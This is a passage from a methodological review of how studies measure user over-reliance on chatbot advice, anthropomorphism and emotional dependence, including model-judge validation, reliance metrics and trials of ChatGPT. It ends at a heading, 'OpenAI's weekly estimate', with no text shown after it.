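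The published test is too small to settle the matter. Even if all 50 conversations had been negatives for a given pattern and the judge had labelled every one correctly, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 6%. A rate of 0.5% would be enough to produce the 539. The judge certainly produced some false positives, because it flagged conversations in which the user played the master. The much higher rate of distortion potential in conversations about relationships is more reliable, because the judge would have to be wrong very often to produce it.

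The screening also lost some real cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, it discarded 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. The test used Opus's ratings rather than human ones as the reference, so the 12% leaves out cases that both models missed. The screening also discarded 78% of all conversations in this test, compared with 93% in the main sample, which suggests that the two sets differed and that the 12% may not apply to the main sample.

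The labels for actual harm were checked even less thoroughly. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the judge's instructions until its labels matched their own on a handful of examples. They argue that an error-prone judge would have produced many false positives as they searched for those examples. This is a reasonable argument against a very high false positive rate, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.02%, which would be enough to account for every regretted action in the count.

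Sharma and colleagues say their method should not be read as providing "high-precision estimates or definitive quantification of disempowerment rates". The counts support the conclusion that these patterns occur and are rare in Claude conversations overall, but not a comparison between rates of 1 in 3,900 and 1 in 6,000.

### The checks on two more common patterns

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people. The model flagged 22.5% of user messages as anthropomorphising the chatbot. Two of the researchers annotated 50 conversations to check the labels, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o's labels for user anthropomorphism were 82% accurate.

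If the sample resembled the full data, a program that always answered "no" would have been about 77% accurate. An accuracy of 82% is also compatible with true rates from 4.5%, if every error was a false positive, to 40.5%, if every error was a miss. Even if the two kinds of error cancelled out and the total was correct, four in ten flagged messages would be false positives.

Karnam and colleagues agreed with each other on the labels much more often than GPT-4o agreed with them. Their kappa was 0.85, which at a prevalence of 22.5% means that the two people agreed on about 95% of messages. GPT-4o's accuracy was 82%, which corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48 if it flagged about as many messages in the sample as the people did. The paper concludes that people found the task almost as hard as the model did because it compares the people's kappa directly with the model's accuracy, although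 the two measures are on different scales.

Yan and colleagues use a codebook that records who attributes a mind to whom. For users' attributions to the assistant, they report an alpha of 0.90 between two trained coders on 30 messages, of which six or seven were positive. One disagreement is enough to lower alpha to 0.90, and a second would have lowered it to about 0.8.

Adding the model judge as a third rater gave an agreement of 0.80. Adding ModernBERT, the smaller model that labelled the main data, gave 0.78, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.00. ModernBERT found four of the six messages that both coders had marked positive, a sensitivity of 67%, but with six cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. In a larger test on 1,422 messages, ModernBERT agreed well with the judge, which shows that it copied the judge's labels well, including any consistent mistakes.

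Yan and colleagues also read 29 messages on which the judge had disagreed with at least one coder, and in 18 of them the coders had disagreed with each other. Reading such disagreements helps separate a judge's mistakes from unclear rules, which a better model wouldn't fix. Because the judge flagged about a third of user messages, false positives also distort this count far less than they would a count of authority projection.

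### How to validate a judge

The easiest first step is to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations from the data being counted. With a sample of 200, a researcher can estimate the share of correct flags to within about seven percentage points. If 60% of the 539 flags were correct, about 320 would be real cases. For very rare patterns, people can read every flagged conversation. At least two people should read each conversation, without knowing how the judge rated it.

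People also have to read conversations that the judge left unflagged, including some that the screening discarded. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) had people check both flagged and unflagged posts for a model that flagged disclosures. The model was wrong in 12% of its high-confidence flags and 41% of its medium-confidence ones. Among 361 unflagged posts, people found six missed disclosures, or 1.7%. A false negative rate is the share of real disclosures that were missed, but the paper uses the term for this 1.7%, which is a share of unflagged posts, and calls it low. If a judge flagged 2,000 of 100,000 posts and missed a disclosure in 1.7% of the rest, it would have missed more than 1,600 and could have caught only about half of the real disclosures.

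A random sample will contain few real cases of a rare pattern, so researchers should oversample likely positives. Pinterest's system gives each item a risk score and picks high-scoring items more often, which raised the share of violations in its samples 6- to 11-fold. It then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. With this method, a conversation with ten times the usual chance of selection would count for a tenth as much.

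Oversampling makes it possible to estimate sensitivity, but most of the remaining effort should go into labelling negatives. In Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate, the part due to sensitivity is multiplied by the square of the true rate. At a true rate of 0.05%, that square is one four-millionth, while the part due to specificity keeps almost its full weight. The negatives should include cases that a judge is likely to get wrong, such as jokes, role-play and users who play the master, again weighted to restore their natural share.

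The interval published for a corrected rate should reflect uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that compared comments on scientific papers. The judge's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94, and the analysis repeatedly resampled both figures and the papers to see how much the corrected rate varied. A specificity of 91 out of 94 would be far too low to measure authority projection, because a 3% false positive rate is much higher than the rate of the pattern itself.

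Error rates from one language may not hold in another, for example because of honorifics like "Sensei". Half of the people who donated their ChatGPT histories lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, but Karnam and colleagues give one accuracy figure for everyone. Researchers who can't check accuracy in each language should limit the count to the languages they have tested.

They also need to repeat the check when either the judge or the model it labels changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates for a different model's output assumes that the judge errs equally often on both. Changing the judge is riskier. Dobi and colleagues found that the share of violations caught differed by more than ten percentage points between models. Pinterest retests its judge at every update and keeps to a fixed version where it can. Yan and colleagues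 could record only their judge's name, GPT-6.1 Terra, because the provider gave no dated version.

A small change in the judge's error rate can create a false trend. If an update raised the hypothetical judge's false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.08%, the observed rate of authority projection would rise from 0.10% to 0.13%. That would look like a 30% increase, even though users' behaviour had not changed.

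## Measuring over-reliance by what people do with advice

A model judge that labelled every message correctly would still miss the tenant's over-reliance, because the conversation did not include the deadline, which was on her desk. Experimenters avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they know.

### The weight people give to advice

The standard design is the judge-advisor experiment, in which the "judge" is the person who decides, not a language model that labels text. A participant answers a question alone, sees some advice and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

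weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a courier expects a delivery round to take 40 minutes. A chatbot estimates 60, and she revises her estimate to 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 minutes towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the chatbot, and 1 would mean she adopted its answer.

The formula fails when the advice matches the first answer, because it divides by zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, although agreement may have made the person much more confident. The formula is also unstable when the advice and the first answer are close. If the courier had started at 59 and ended at 61, the weight would be 2, and if she had ended at 57 it would be −2, although she moved only two minutes either way. Averages also hide differences between people. The mean weight is 0.5 whether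 half the group ignores the advice and half adopts it, or everyone moves halfway toward it. Some people would have changed their answer without any advice, so a careful study needs a comparison group that answers twice and receives none.

A bigger limitation is that the formula leaves out the correct answer. The courier's weight is 0.75 whether her revision made her estimate better or worse. The revision cuts her error from 22 minutes to 7 if the round takes 62 minutes, but raises it from 2 to 13 if the round takes 42.

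What the weight should be depends on how accurate each party usually is. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight on average is

best weight = (person's error)² / [(person's error)² + (adviser's error)²]

where "error" means the typical size of a miss. If the courier is typically out by 20 minutes and the chatbot by 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. At 0.75 she would be giving the chatbot slightly too little credit.

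### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Many questions don't have numerical answers, so researchers count how often people follow the advice instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, distinguishes over-reliance, which means following incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. If five of 100 recommendations are wrong, a nurse who follows only the other 95 doesn't over-rely at all, while a colleague who follows only those five over-relies every time. Researchers therefore can't measure over-reliance from how often people follow advice unless they also check whether the advice was correct.

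It also matters what the person would have answered alone. As *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains, someone who ends up with the chatbot's correct answer may have recognised good advice, or may have held the same view from the start. A first answer separates these cases. Max Schemmer and colleagues built two rates on it:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which they switched to the right answer.
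- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which they kept their answer.

For example, a trainee at an auction house might judge whether each of 100 coins is genuine or fake, ask a chatbot, and then decide.

| Trainee's first answer | Chatbot's advice | Coins | Trainee right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
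| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 80%, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. Her score rises from 60 to 78. Sixteen of the chatbot's 20 errors end up in her final answers, but she had already made ten of those mistakes before asking. She switched from a right answer to the chatbot's wrong one only six times.

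A second trainee who adopted every answer would have rates of 100% and 0% and would score 80, two more than the first trainee. But the first trainee has some ability to tell good advice from bad, since she switched for 80% of the right advice that contradicted her and 60% of the wrong advice, while the second has none. Researchers need both rates because final scores alone would rank the trainee with worse judgment higher.

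The rates also have weaknesses. Her self-reliance rate is based on only ten coins, so one decision changes it by ten percentage points, and a more accurate chatbot would leave even fewer cases to measure. When a question has more than two options, a person can switch from one wrong answer to another, which neither rate counts. People may also do better in this procedure than they would at home, because committing to an answer first could make them think harder than when they can put the question straight to the chatbot.

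### Following personal advice

Studies of personal advice mostly count how often people follow it, because nobody knows the right answer to questions such as whether a particular person should change jobs. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people from a representative British sample to chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

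The rate was also high in the control group, where 59.5% of people who received suggestions from GPT-4o in conversations about hobbies said they had acted on them. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the rate by 16 percentage points. The rest of the 75.6% may reflect a general willingness to try suggestions, or to report having tried them.

It doesn't measure over-reliance either. Another model checked every reply and blocked potentially harmful ones before participants saw them. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one. Most of the remaining advice was presumably sensible, and following sensible advice isn't a mistake. The study also didn't record what people would have done without the advice. Someone told to go to bed earlier may already have been planning to. Existing plans can't fully explain why people followed the advice, though, because participants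 were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them.

Luettgau and colleagues are most concerned that people didn't seem to adjust to the stakes. More than 60% followed advice that language models rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the advised action was. Among people who called their problem very severe, 62% reported following the chatbot's advice. It would be worrying if people acted on such advice without checking it, but the study can't show that they did. A participant who took a suggestion about medication to a doctor, and acted only once the doctor agreed, would still have reported following the advice. If the advice was as sound for serious problems as for trivial ones, a steady rate of following it would be desirable, provided that people checked more when more was at stake.

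Following the advice brought no clear benefit over chatting about hobbies. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a problem reported about the same well-being as the control group. In both groups, people who followed advice reported larger improvements, so readiness to make changes may explain those improvements.

### Puzzles with planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled when the chatbot gave wrong answers. They used seven puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting but incorrect answer that comes to mind quickly. In a puzzle of this style, a notebook and a pen might cost £2.20 together, with the notebook costing £2 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

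Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

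Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that the user no longer works out an answer themselves. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and stays in charge of the rest.

The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot caused mistakes, because participants didn't record a first answer and the planted error was the one people tend to make without help. Comparing them with the group without a chatbot gives a better idea of its effect. That group solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with the chatbot solved 31.5% of those for which it was set to be wrong, a drop of 14.3 points. Many of these people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8% of puzzles for which they did open it, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. So out of every 100 times that someone consulted it and got a wrong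 answer, they followed that answer about 80 times. All 80 are over-reliance by definition, but in only about 27 of them would the person have been right without the chatbot.

The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points when the chatbot was right. With its help, people solved 71% of those puzzles overall.

"Surrender" also implies something about how people were thinking, but the experiment recorded what they answered. Someone who works out 20p, opens the chat to check and reads 20p has made some effort and had a wrong answer confirmed. Others may have known that chatbots usually solve such puzzles, and they couldn't have known that the researchers had rigged this one. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more reliable system can be best. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) made the errors easier to spot. At the end of a five-day trial, they tested whether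 people would accept impossible suggestions from an AI.

Participants' confidence is better evidence that they weren't checking much. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet participants who had it were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for those without it. The chatbot group's confidence didn't fall significantly as they faced more wrong answers.

Two further experiments, with 485 and 450 people, changed the conditions. One gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The other paid some of its participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and immediately told them whether they were right.

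| Experiment and condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The last column matters most because it shows how well people told good advice from bad. They followed more of the correct advice and far less of the wrong advice when they had a reason to care and a way to learn. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but people who had stopped using their own judgment altogether would not have improved.

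Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so we can't tell from their results which one helped. Feedback probably mattered, since it revealed that the chatbot made mistakes. People who ask a chatbot for help at home seldom get feedback so quickly. The tenant, for example, will learn that the advice was wrong only when her claim fails.

Seven trick puzzles can't establish that AI is now as influential in decision making as intuition and deliberation, a view Wharton Executive Education (2026) attributes to Shaw and Nave. The puzzles suit the study of planted errors because their wrong answers look right, but many everyday mistakes are easier to notice.

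### Good reasons, bad reasons and none

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave people advice about a moral dilemma, with or without an argument for it, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Participants accepted advice with an argument no more readily than advice without one, which is close to what we would expect if they took advice without any scrutiny. *Justification optional*, another version of the paper, reports 1,269 participants.

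The same was true when they believed that the advice came from a person, so the effect isn't specific to machines. Krügel and colleagues suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and that chatbots add to the problem mainly by making advice so readily available.

Landes (2026) reports three studies of how people revise moral judgments after a language model advises them. In the third, the model gave good reasons for its recommendation, absurd reasons or none. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, which agrees with Krügel and colleagues. But absurd reasons appeared to make the advice less persuasive, and Akbulut and colleagues cite this result as evidence that people don't adopt AI advice blindly.

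These findings are compatible if people hold advice to a low standard, reading it closely enough to reject nonsense but accepting whatever seems good enough, without giving extra credit for a careful argument. A confident explanation of why the pen costs 20p would meet that standard, which would explain the high rates in the puzzle experiments even if participants were still thinking.

People may also want something from an adviser besides an answer to adopt. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three chatbots answered each dilemma. For a parent who puts family first, one chatbot might recommend keeping the time because being present matters. Another might recommend the same because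 it leaves the parent free for a bigger job later, and a third might recommend the promotion because the money would support the family.

Participants most often said they would consult the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40% of the choices, about 10 points more than the chatbot that shared only the decision and 8 more than the one that shared both. Participants who chose it may have wanted to hear the other side, since people looking for approval would be unlikely to choose a chatbot that disagreed with their decision. Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the chatbot that was supposed to oppose them.

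Participants' willingness to use a chatbot also depended on what it would be allowed to do. When they imagined new tasks, they chose to consult none of the three 12% of the time, but this rose to 38% when the chatbot would act on their behalf. Although the tasks were hypothetical, a study that measures only whether people ask for advice will overstate how much of the decision they are prepared to hand over.

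### Does seeing a mind make people defer?

The tenant thanked her chatbot for caring and then followed its advice. Many people who warn about humanlike chatbots connect the two. Colombatto and colleagues tested the connection with the 410 Americans whose ratings of ChatGPT's mental capacities appeared earlier.

Besides giving ratings, each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. These choices actually came from people who had taken the quiz before, which let the researchers control the advice. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' first answers (62.7%).

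The advice contradicted participants on 39% of the questions, and they switched on 58% of those. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, not significantly better than before the advice. These averages imply that people switched about 60% of the time when the advice was right and about 57% of the time when it was wrong. In Schemmer's terms, relative AI reliance was roughly 60% and relative self-reliance roughly 43%. Participants could barely tell good advice from bad, but they had little information to judge it by, since they saw only the name of a country. They did not become warier with practice, and switched slightly more often in the second half of the quiz than in the first.

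People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. A rating 10 points higher out of 100 was associated with a rise of roughly 3 percentage points in advice-taking. After controlling for intelligence ratings, people who thought ChatGPT had a greater capacity for experiences such as happiness or fear took its advice slightly less often.

Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness had a very weak negative correlation with advice-taking (−0.10). The data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Yet people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Researchers who asked only about trust would have had reason to think that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people defer to it, even though people's decisions showed no evidence of this.

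Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased. Another possibility is that different kinds of people use different products. Participants who often used companion apps attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. Such users might value a chatbot for its company but have a low opinion of its knowledge of geography.

The study measured attributions without changing them, so it can't prove that attributing intelligence to ChatGPT makes people take its advice. People who had just accepted many suggestions could instead have concluded that ChatGPT was intelligent. There is little sign of this, since participants who did the quiz first rated its intelligence at 60 on average, and those who did the ratings first rated it at 58. An experiment that changed people's attributions would be more convincing. It looks feasible,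 because Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, found that describing a language model as a companion affects which mental capacities people attribute to it.

A population quiz is also a poor test of how perceived feeling affects deference, because an adviser doesn't need emotions to know whether Colombia has more people than Germany. A person deciding whether to forgive a friend might give more weight to a chatbot that seems to understand hurt. The tenant's case mixes factual and emotional questions. The result counts against the general claim that people defer to whatever seems conscious, but it doesn't show whether they do so when the advice concerns feelings.

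### Models that display their reasoning

Many current models generate intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before answering. This text tends to improve the answer. Some products show it to users, often as a summary or a label such as "analysing". It may not correspond to the process that produced the answer.

Lack and colleagues apply their distinction between mind attribution and deference to this display. Text like "First, I identify the relevant variables" sounds like a person working through a problem, so users come to see the model as something that reasons. As with other signs of a mind, they argue, deference becomes likely when users also think the model's judgment is better than their own.

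Lack and colleagues trace this sense of superiority to two older ideas that chatbots combine. People have long expected machines to be precise and objective, and they expect a fluent speaker to understand what is being said. A user who holds both beliefs may assume that a model that does well at one task will do well at others. Their example is people trusting a system that detects pneumonia on chest scans to recognise rarer diseases. They also cite a study in which some medical staff, after seeing explanations that contradicted known medical facts, concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

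The population quiz supports part of this, since perceived intelligence was associated with taking advice and perceived feeling was not. An experiment on skin diagnosis that Lack and colleagues describe also supports part of it. Explanations made lay people more inclined to accept a machine's errors, while experienced doctors resisted the errors better. Doctors have less reason to think that a model knows more than they do, but they are also better at spotting a wrong diagnosis and would resist it for that reason whatever they thought of the model.

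The quiz doesn't separate superiority from human-likeness as neatly as Lack and colleagues' argument requires. Reasoning, knowing and planning are mental capacities, so a high intelligence rating is itself a form of mind attribution. Superiority is also a comparison, and Colombatto and colleagues asked only about ChatGPT. A geography teacher could give it 80 out of 100 for knowledge and still think that she knows more. The data favour perceived competence over perceived feeling, which is a narrower conclusion than Lack and colleagues draw.

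Displays of thinking have had modest effects in experiments. Cox and colleagues showed 234 people a chatbot with "thinking" that stressed expertise, "thinking" that stressed emotional support, or no visible thinking. On a 0 to 100 scale that combined feeling understood with trust, the expertise version averaged 71.6, compared with 61.7 for the version with no visible thinking. The emotional version averaged 65.4, which was not significantly higher than no thinking.

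This result gives only uncertain support to the view that apparent expertise matters more than apparent warmth, because ratings of competence, the measure closest to what Lack and colleagues mean by superiority, didn't differ significantly between the three versions. Participants called the expertise version competent in their written comments, but they rated its competence 5.6 out of 7, against 5.2 for the version that showed nothing. Only one of the four items on the combined scale mentioned trust. The other three asked whether the chatbot had understood the user's goals, needs and intentions.

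The "thinking" in this experiment consisted of statements of intent, such as an aim to give guidance based on evidence, rather than reasoning. Announcing one's own expertise is a form of self-promotion. The researchers did not record whether anyone acted on the advice. When asked about their willingness to follow it, one participant credited the chatbot's "professional nature", and another said that a warmer tone "made me more willing to listen". People may defer for more than one reason, with competence mattering more for facts and warmth for personal troubles.

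The moral-advice experiments cast further doubt on the idea that displayed reasoning makes a chatbot seem superior. If it did, adding an argument should make the chatbot's advice more persuasive, but in two separate sets of studies it did not. However, those arguments came with the advice rather than in a separate "thinking" panel, and few people may regard a machine as their better on moral dilemmas. Lack and colleagues themselves say that a visible chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference.

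A direct test would independently vary whether people see the model's reasoning and whether they learn that the model scores above or below them on similar questions. It would include both right and wrong advice and record people's answers before and after they see it. If people defer because they think the model is better than they are, those who learn that it scores below them should mostly keep their first answers, however well its reasoning reads.

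## Measuring emotional dependence

An experimenter can detect over-reliance by planting a wrong answer. Emotional dependence shows most clearly when people lose access to the chatbot, but the largest studies never removed access. Their evidence comes from questionnaires, the emotional content of conversations and the time people spend chatting, which can give conflicting results.

### Use, support, attachment and dependence

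Four people might each spend an hour a day with a chatbot. A translator checks idioms with it and would go back to a dictionary without much regret. A nurse tells it about her bad shifts and also tells her sister. A student turns to one persona whenever he is upset, tries new things more readily because he can talk them over with it, and misses it on holiday. A night porter has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it within days. He no longer answers his friends' messages, and he lies awake when the service is down.

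The translator is only a frequent user. The nurse uses the chatbot for emotional support, which is common. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, according to *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Among users in severe psychological distress, the share is almost half. These figures don't show how many of these users would struggle without it.

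The student is attached in a stricter sense than the everyday one. Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it.

The porter is emotionally dependent. Distress at losing the chatbot is part of the definition, and the other signs indicate how serious the problem is. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation:

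| Sign | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at loss of access | Lying awake during an outage | A deadline the user can't meet without the tool |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Deleting the app and reinstalling it | A new task that requires the app |
| Displacement of people | Cancelling plans in order to chat | Friends who had already drifted away |
| Impaired functioning | Missing sleep or work | Depression that began before the chatbot use |

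### Questionnaires for dependence and attachment

The main trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), measured emotional dependence with the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), which comes from research on relationships (Sirvent-Ruiz et al., 2022). It measured compulsive use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS), which comes from research on addiction and which Sen-Chi Yu and colleagues published in 2024 in what they called a preliminary report.

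Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined the two traditions in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asking users of AI companions about attachment and, separately, about three signs of addiction.

| Measure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-9 | Dependence on a partner | Subordination and intense longing, loss of autonomy, self-deception and negative feelings |
| PCUS | Addiction | Preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control, use to change one's mood |
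| Measures used by Hwang and colleagues | Attachment and addiction | Attachment; salience (the activity dominates thinking); tolerance (needing more for the same effect); withdrawal |

Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues validated their scale for dependence on people, so it may not be valid for dependence on software. A person can subordinate their wishes to a demanding partner, but most chatbots demand little, so a low score on subordination may reflect the chatbot's behavior more than the user's dependence. A student who writes every essay with ChatGPT could score high on the addiction items for preoccupation and loss of control without any emotional bond. Tolerance is also hard to interpret, since people often spend more time with a new friend each month without needing the extra time to feel the same satisfaction.

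To validate a scale of emotional dependence on chatbots, researchers would have to show that high scorers are the people clinicians independently judge to be dependent, and that the scores predict who copes badly when the service fails. It wouldn't be enough to show that people answer the items consistently.

Fang and colleagues also used the Adult Attachment Scale, which measures how strongly someone tends to become attached to other people, not to the chatbot. Participants with higher scores were lonelier at the end of the trial.

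### Emotional language in ChatGPT conversations

The trial was half of a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025. In the other half, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million real conversations for emotional language without any person reading them.

The researchers gave a model judge 25 sets of instructions, called classifiers. Five broad classifiers covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. If one of these flagged a conversation, the model checked it for related patterns from a list of twenty, such as a user who prefers the chatbot to people or an assistant that uses a pet name. This produced about 36 million labels, roughly twelve per conversation. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being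 on ChatGPT* (2025) refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which makes the sample of about three million conversations sound much larger than it was.

The classifiers' instructions were sometimes too broad to identify dependence. The classifier for distress at unavailability also covered frustration when the chatbot was slow or failed "to serve the user's purpose", so it could flag a programmer for swearing about bad code. The classifier for affectionate language counted "Thank you for being here".

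Phang and colleagues compared a random group of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered classifiers regularly, and a few people triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Among power users with enough data, the share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell over three months for most but rose for a small group.

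An average over all users would therefore hide the people most likely to be affected. The concentration is convincing, but the researchers selected this group for heavy use of one feature, so its top tenth does not correspond to a tenth of all ChatGPT users.

A pop-up survey received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random group and 1,743 from power users. One item was "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend", and another asked whether losing access to ChatGPT for a while would upset the respondent. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of each group did. The item about losing access doesn't distinguish people who would miss ChatGPT's company from people who rely on it for work. Users also chose whether to respond, so the survey can't show how common either feeling is.

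The researchers compared survey answers with conversations for the roughly 400 respondents who had held enough conversations in English. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect a real difference between users, although it doesn't show that the difference is dependence.

### The four-week trial

In an earlier sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. The trial was a better test of whether hearing a voice makes people more emotional, because the researchers, rather than the participants, decided who used voice.

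The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to chat with GPT-4o through special ChatGPT accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who completed the study received $100 each. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They instructed the neutral voice to be formal and emotionally restrained, and the engaging voice to express feelings and reflect the user's. Each participant also had one of three tasks: discuss a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), discuss a non-personal topic each day (such as how historical events shaped technology), or chat with no set topic. The three modes and three tasks made nine conditions of about 109 people each.

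| Condition | Average minutes per day | Emotional dependence at the end, for equal time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | Comparison group for the voices |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 0.07 lower |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 0.11 lower |
| No set topic | 6.02 | Comparison group for the topics |
| Personal topics | 5.12 | 0.06 lower |
| Non-personal topics | 4.92 | Higher among heavy users |

These differences are very small on a scale from 1 to 5. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45, close to the minimum. A gap of 0.1 could mean that everyone differed slightly or that one person in ten differed by a whole point, and only the second would matter much in practice.

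The advantage of voice may also be partly an artefact of how the researchers measured time. For all conversations, they counted the gap between messages if it was under a minute, and otherwise counted 15 seconds. Three minutes spent typing about a breakup would therefore count as 15 seconds. Text users probably spent longer chatting than voice users with the same recorded time, which could explain some of their higher dependence. People given a voice chatbot also chose to talk for longer, so a comparison at equal time doesn't show the overall effect of giving someone one. The text version also kept ChatGPT's default personality, so the comparison can't separate the effect of voice from that of personality.

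In the earlier sample from the open platform, voice conversations were more emotional than text ones, but when the researchers assigned the mode in the trial, participants who typed used more emotional language than those who spoke. Phang and colleagues suggest that people looking for an emotional conversation choose voice, which would explain the earlier result. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one but didn't clearly lead users to express more.

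### What heavy use can and can't show

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial with higher dependence and more problematic use. They were also lonelier and socialised less. Dependence and problematic use increased most clearly among the heaviest users.

The researchers randomised voice and topic but not how long people chatted, so the study can't establish that heavy use makes people dependent. People who were becoming dependent may have chatted more, or a breakup in the second week may have increased both chatting and dependence. The researchers controlled for dependence at the end of the first week, but this can't rule out either possibility. If a few days of chatting were enough to create a bond, the first-week score would also have included part of the effect.

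The trial had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

Before-and-after scores can be misleading. In one set of results, people who socialised least at the start used the chatbot slightly more, and heavier users tended to lose social contact. Yet the people who socialised least at the start tended to gain contact, probably because of regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually solitary week will probably report more social contact next time, whatever they do in between. Researchers who recruited only isolated people and gave them a chatbot could mistake this increase for a benefit of the chatbot.

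The trial also gives reason to doubt that emotional language is a good sign of dependence. People who began lonelier used more of it, but Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for people who began more dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Counting emotional messages could miss some dependent users because, as Fang and colleagues suggest, some people may come to need the chatbot more for decisions and problem-solving than for comfort.

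Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or who thought it was affected by their emotions, reported more dependence on it. The researchers asked about these beliefs only at the end of the study, so dependence could just as easily have shaped the beliefs as the other way around.

### OpenAI's weekly estimate

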